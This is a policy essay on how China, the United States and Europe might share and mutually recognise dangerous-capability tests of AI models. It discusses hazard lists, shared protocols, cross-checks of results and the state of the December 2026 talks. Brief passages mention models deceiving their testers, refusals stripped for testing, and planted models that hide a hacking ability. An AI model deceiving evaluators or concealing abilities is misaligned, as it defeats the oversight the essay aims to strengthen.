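The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, produced a usable first draft of the risks such recognition could cover in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, set out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers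 or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Weapons, cyberattack and self-copying are the easiest of these to test for, and laboratories in both countries have already done so in some form. Judging when a system has "unduly" increased its power is much harder. Tests can detect some deception, but a model that is good at deceiving its testers is also the most likely to pass. A first list could leave out power-seeking and treat deception as a reason to doubt the other results.

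The scientists in Beijing did not speak for their governments. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 official and corporate documents from the United States and China. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted their contents with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, and compared which risks the documents covered and which ways of governing AI they favored. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the importance of consulting many different groups.

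This is encouraging, but only weak evidence for a shared list of catastrophes. Two governments can both want reliable systems and disagree completely about which failures are intolerable. Documents also show what officials were willing to write down, which may differ from what they would fund tests for.

Chinese negotiators seem to want to discuss definitions. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, which had spoken to people on the Chinese side. The first of the article's three possible topics for the November talks is how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviors amount to serious loss of control.

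The negotiators should probably define each hazard by a physical or technical outcome, as California does with its thresholds for deaths and property damage. A definition such as "a model completes an attack on a simulated power grid without human direction" leaves little room for politics, unlike "a model endangers national security."

### Agreeing on methods

Sharing a method is less risky than sharing a full test, and researchers who have studied cooperation between rivals tend to favor starting with methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States. It argues that competing companies and countries have a common interest in some safety research, such as risk evaluation and verification.

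Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that cooperation may be suitable on shared protocols and on verification mechanisms, which let one party check another's claims about an AI system. They don't include dangerous-capability tests, which is unsurprising because sharing a good set of questions on nerve agents could at least advance dangerous capabilities and reveal sensitive information.

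A protocol for the cyber hazard could specify the kind of network the model has to attack, whether anyone defends it, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how the testers remove its refusals. Each side would then build its own network to that specification and keep the details private, so neither would learn the other's actual test and a developer couldn't train its model on both.

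Biology needs more care, but tests can use harmless laboratory problems in place of dangerous ones. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. An American official couldn't tell a Chinese colleague which of a model's answers were correct, or even confirm that a question was a good one. I don't expect a shared test of models' nuclear weapons knowledge for a long time, but the arrangement could start without one.

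### Testing the same models

The two sides should start with open models, one Chinese and one American, since neither laboratory needs permission to test them.

The international network of AI safety institutes has practiced joint testing since 2024, and its experience suggests that joint testing between China and the United States will be slow to develop. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented claims and performance in several languages. The second covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others and that automated grading needed human checks. The third tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack, and its organizers focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores.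 If friendly governments needed this much practice, China and the United States will surely need more.

Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which took that name in December 2025. China was not a founding member, and there is no sign that it has joined since. Singapore is a member and also has good relations with Chinese researchers, so it could host a joint test without asking either side to join the other's organisation.

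China has proposed its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China's action plan, published at the same time, called for a system of risk testing and for sharing information about threats, so joint tests would fit its stated aims. But no program of dangerous-capability tests under the organization has surfaced, and American membership looks unlikely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The organization may be more useful for passing test methods to developing countries than for comparing Chinese and American results.

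Tests on open models won't show how a laboratory behaves when it is the only one with access to a model. An independent group could learn something about this by training a few models to conceal a hacking ability, hiding them among the ordinary ones, and seeing whether each laboratory finds the ability. A laboratory that misses such an ability half the time has only about a 3 percent chance of finding it in all five of five such models. This is a good test of skill but a poor test of honesty, because no minister will pressure a laboratory over a model that doesn't belong to an important company.

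### Comparing results

Each laboratory should run both sides' tests at least once, on open models and with questions that both are willing to give away. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the tests or the testers. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Score on the Chinese test | Score on the European test |
|---|---|---|
| First case, Shanghai laboratory | 40% | 60% |
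| First case, Rotterdam laboratory | 42% | 61% |
| Second case, Shanghai laboratory | 40% | 41% |
| Second case, Rotterdam laboratory | 60% | 62% |

In the first case, the laboratories' results agree, and the Chinese test is harder. The regulators can account for this by deciding what score on each test should worry them. In the second case, the tests give similar results, but the Rotterdam laboratory gets much better performance from the same model. The Shanghai laboratory may have made fewer attempts, may be less skilled or may be holding back. Records of its attempts would help show which.

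The sides should also decide beforehand how large a gap between their scores matters. If each laboratory asks its own 400 questions and the model gets about half of them right, the two scores can easily differ by 7 percentage points through chance, so a 6-point gap would not be worth a political argument. With 100 questions each, chance can easily produce a gap of about 14 points.

### Accepting named results

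Recognition could start very small. The EU's Code of Practice generally calls for outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the riskiest models. The AI Office could accept the Shanghai laboratory as a qualified outside evaluator for cyber offense, on one version of one model. The Hangzhou company would still have to give the AI Office the rest of its file, including an assessment of the other systemic risks.

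A regulator could treat good and bad results differently. The Shanghai laboratory has little reason to invent a finding that a leading Chinese model can attack a power grid, so foreign authorities could act on such a warning at once. A reassuring result deserves more suspicion, and they could wait to rely on it until the laboratory has a track record. A Chinese laboratory might gain from exaggerating the danger of American models, so a warning about one of those would need a second test.

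Reciprocity is a problem because the binding Chinese rules don't require a test of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, so a Western result has nothing to replace in a CAC filing. American federal testing is voluntary, so a Chinese result has little to replace there either. Recognition would therefore start mostly between testing institutes, which could use each other's results to decide which models to examine first. The British institute may be the easiest Western partner because it already concentrates on severe hazards, but it can't promise a developer anything in return.

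### Retesting and withdrawing

An accepted result should lapse when the developer changes the model substantially. It should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because new attack methods can make an old result wrong even if the model stays the same.

Each side would also recheck some results at random, much as aviation authorities check selected points of a foreign approval. If one side rechecks 20 percent of the other's reports, and a recheck always exposes a false one, it has about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of ten falsified reports but only a 20 percent chance of catching a single one. Random checks would therefore probably catch a laboratory that cheats routinely but miss one that cheats once, for the model its government cares about most, so the most capable models should get a second test every time.

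The retest of a closed model requires access, so the arrangement could let foreign testers work at the developer's office on its machines, or send the model questions through a special interface with refusals turned off. If the developer refuses both, acceptance should end automatically for that model. Either side should also be able to withdraw from the arrangement on one hazard without ending the rest, so that a dispute over biology doesn't end a working arrangement on cyberattack.

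### What the US–China talks had produced by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the talks had produced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, general promises on human control, and plans for further discussion. The American side says testing is on the agenda, but only as an exchange of practices.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The new dialogue began in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Using an existing mechanism may be convenient, but it means AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to create the incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish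 AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. On 10 November he said he expected that meeting to include an exchange of best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest official statement that assessments are on the agenda, but he did not suggest that either country would accept the other's results.

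It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the next round of the dialogue itself would be on 27 November. No account of a meeting on that date had appeared by early December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

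The incident channel is also hard to judge. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements hadn't explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's second topic for the November talks rightly covered much of this: which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what to do about a country that fails to report. No answers to these questions have been published.

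The two governments describe their talks differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Inter-governmental dialogue on AI |
| Testing before release | Exchange of best practices | Absent from the reported statements |
| Human control | Humans always take part in military decisions | AI remains under human control |
| Result of the Shenzhen summit | "Joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI |
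| Wider framework | Opposition to global regulation | The UN as the main channel |

American and Chinese officials haven't published a common statement about human control of AI, so they will find it difficult to write a common definition of losing control. Their separate accounts don't contradict each other, but they differ in source and detail. The American version comes from Bessent's remarks on television, and VOA found no written statement that included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his words with a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which said only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

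Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, but he announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI, but the article found no major breakthrough.

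Disagreement over the wider framework could affect testing directly. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson saying that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. If China wanted a UN body to approve the hazard list, the United States would probably refuse. Even if it accepted, nearly 200 governments would take a long time to agree on the list.

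The technology dispute is getting worse. United Daily News reported that on 1 December the Commerce Ministry protested against American limits on renting computing power abroad and against sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups that Washington accuses of stealing trade secrets. Such measures could hinder joint tests, because a large cyber test needs a lot of computing power and an American laboratory would probably need legal permission to work with a developer under sanctions.

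Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, takes a more hopeful view in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. If he is right, a narrow testing arrangement may suit Washington quite well, because it involves no chip sales or model transfers. Beijing would have to decide whether it could accept that bargain.

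Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first in building trust and institutions. The state has a clear definition of catastrophic risk but no testing center comparable to the federal one, so it could contribute more to the hazard list than to the tests. It also can't override federal sanctions or export controls.

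### Objections to a narrow core

China may regard threats to political order as catastrophic. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2009 China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed an agreement on information security that treated the spread of information harmful to a country's political system as a threat, alongside attacks on computer networks. A Chinese negotiator could similarly argue that an AI system organizing mass protests is a major cyber incident. Yuyuan Tantian's article already mentions deepfakes and social trust in its discussion of the wider talks.

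The two sides need to agree only on the catastrophes that appear on both their lists, and each can go on testing for everything else at home. Their disagreement over the rest would prevent recognition if China refused to cooperate on weapons unless the West also accepted threats to political stability as a hazard. A vague definition that each side read differently would be worse than an open refusal, because the disagreement would emerge only when somebody reported the first incident.

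Critics of Chinese censorship might object that any recognition makes the system behind it look respectable. Chinese state media could report a limited agreement on cyber tests as Western approval of Chinese AI regulation, and many readers would never see a correction. Western governments can reduce this risk by recognizing a named laboratory instead of the CAC, and by stating in the agreement that it doesn't cover any content rule. They already deal with Chinese aviation officials without endorsing Chinese press law. Recognition would still lend the system some respectability, and people who live under the censorship may reasonably give that harm more weight than foreign safety researchers do. I think the harm is worth accepting for reliable warnings about weapons, but not for a symbolic agreement that produces no test results.

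The security objection is harder to answer. A detailed test can teach someone how to carry out the dangerous task it covers, a list of successful attacks can help a hostile state, and an intelligence service could use even a plain score to choose which model to steal. Chinese law may also require a laboratory to report software flaws to its government. Participants can avoid much of this risk by exchanging protocols and scores but not test questions or attacks, and by leaving closed models with laboratories in their own country.

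But the less the sides exchange, the less they can check. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Before the comparison, each laboratory computes a short code, called a hash, from each question and the model's answer to it, and sends the codes to the other side. If the laboratory first adds some random characters to each record, the codes reveal almost nothing about the records, but a record changed later will no longer match its code. The other side then asks to see 20 of 400 records, chosen at random. If the laboratory has altered 10 percent of its records since sending the codes, the sample will include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. The method can't detect records that were false from the start, and for the most dangerous questions even 20 may be too many to show.

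Europeans could rightly object that the core leaves out much of what their law protects. It would include no test for discrimination or privacy, and probably none for harmful manipulation, although the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess it. European regulators would have to cover these areas themselves, so recognition would save them only part of the work. The omissions would be a decisive reason not to call the core a safety assessment of the whole model, but they are a much weaker reason to reject its cyber results, because Europeans who care about privacy also benefit if cyberattacks don't shut down hospitals. Governments might spend their limited testing budgets on the hazards they share with China and neglect the others, and the AI Office should watch for this in its own staffing.

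Finally, a company or government could use a good result to resist further questions. The Hangzhou company might tell a German regulator that its model has "passed" and that another test would be a trade barrier. American companies would be just as tempted to say this in Brussels. The simplest protection is for the laboratories to report what the model did, under which conditions and on what date, without issuing a pass, and for each regulator to judge the results for itself. The agreement should also state that any authority may test again without first showing that the earlier result was wrong. A party's refusal to sign such a clause would suggest that it intends to use good results to block further tests.

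### When less than recognition is enough

Governments could also stop after the second step and only exchange methods. Each side would improve its own tests without having to trust anyone else's results. This seems to be what Bessent had in mind in November. Exchanging methods is enough when each government can already access the models it worries about, or when the tests are still too immature for a result to mean much. Tests for biological risk may remain that immature for some time. An exchange of methods would also withstand worsening relations better than the other options, since a test protocol remains useful after the talks stop.

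Parallel testing goes further, with both sides testing the same models and comparing results while keeping their own tests. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 worked without either government recognizing the other's regime, and a Chinese laboratory could join a similar exercise on an open model. This will usually be enough for open models, and the Chinese result provides a second opinion that may reveal something the Western laboratory missed. Parallel testing also produces the record a regulator would want before accepting the other side's results.

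Recognition becomes valuable when a government can't test a model itself because the model is closed, unreleased or used only inside the company that developed it. A Chinese laboratory may then be the only outside organization with access to it. Smaller countries without a testing laboratory will depend on foreign results in any case, and would be better off with results checked by both Chinese and Western testers.
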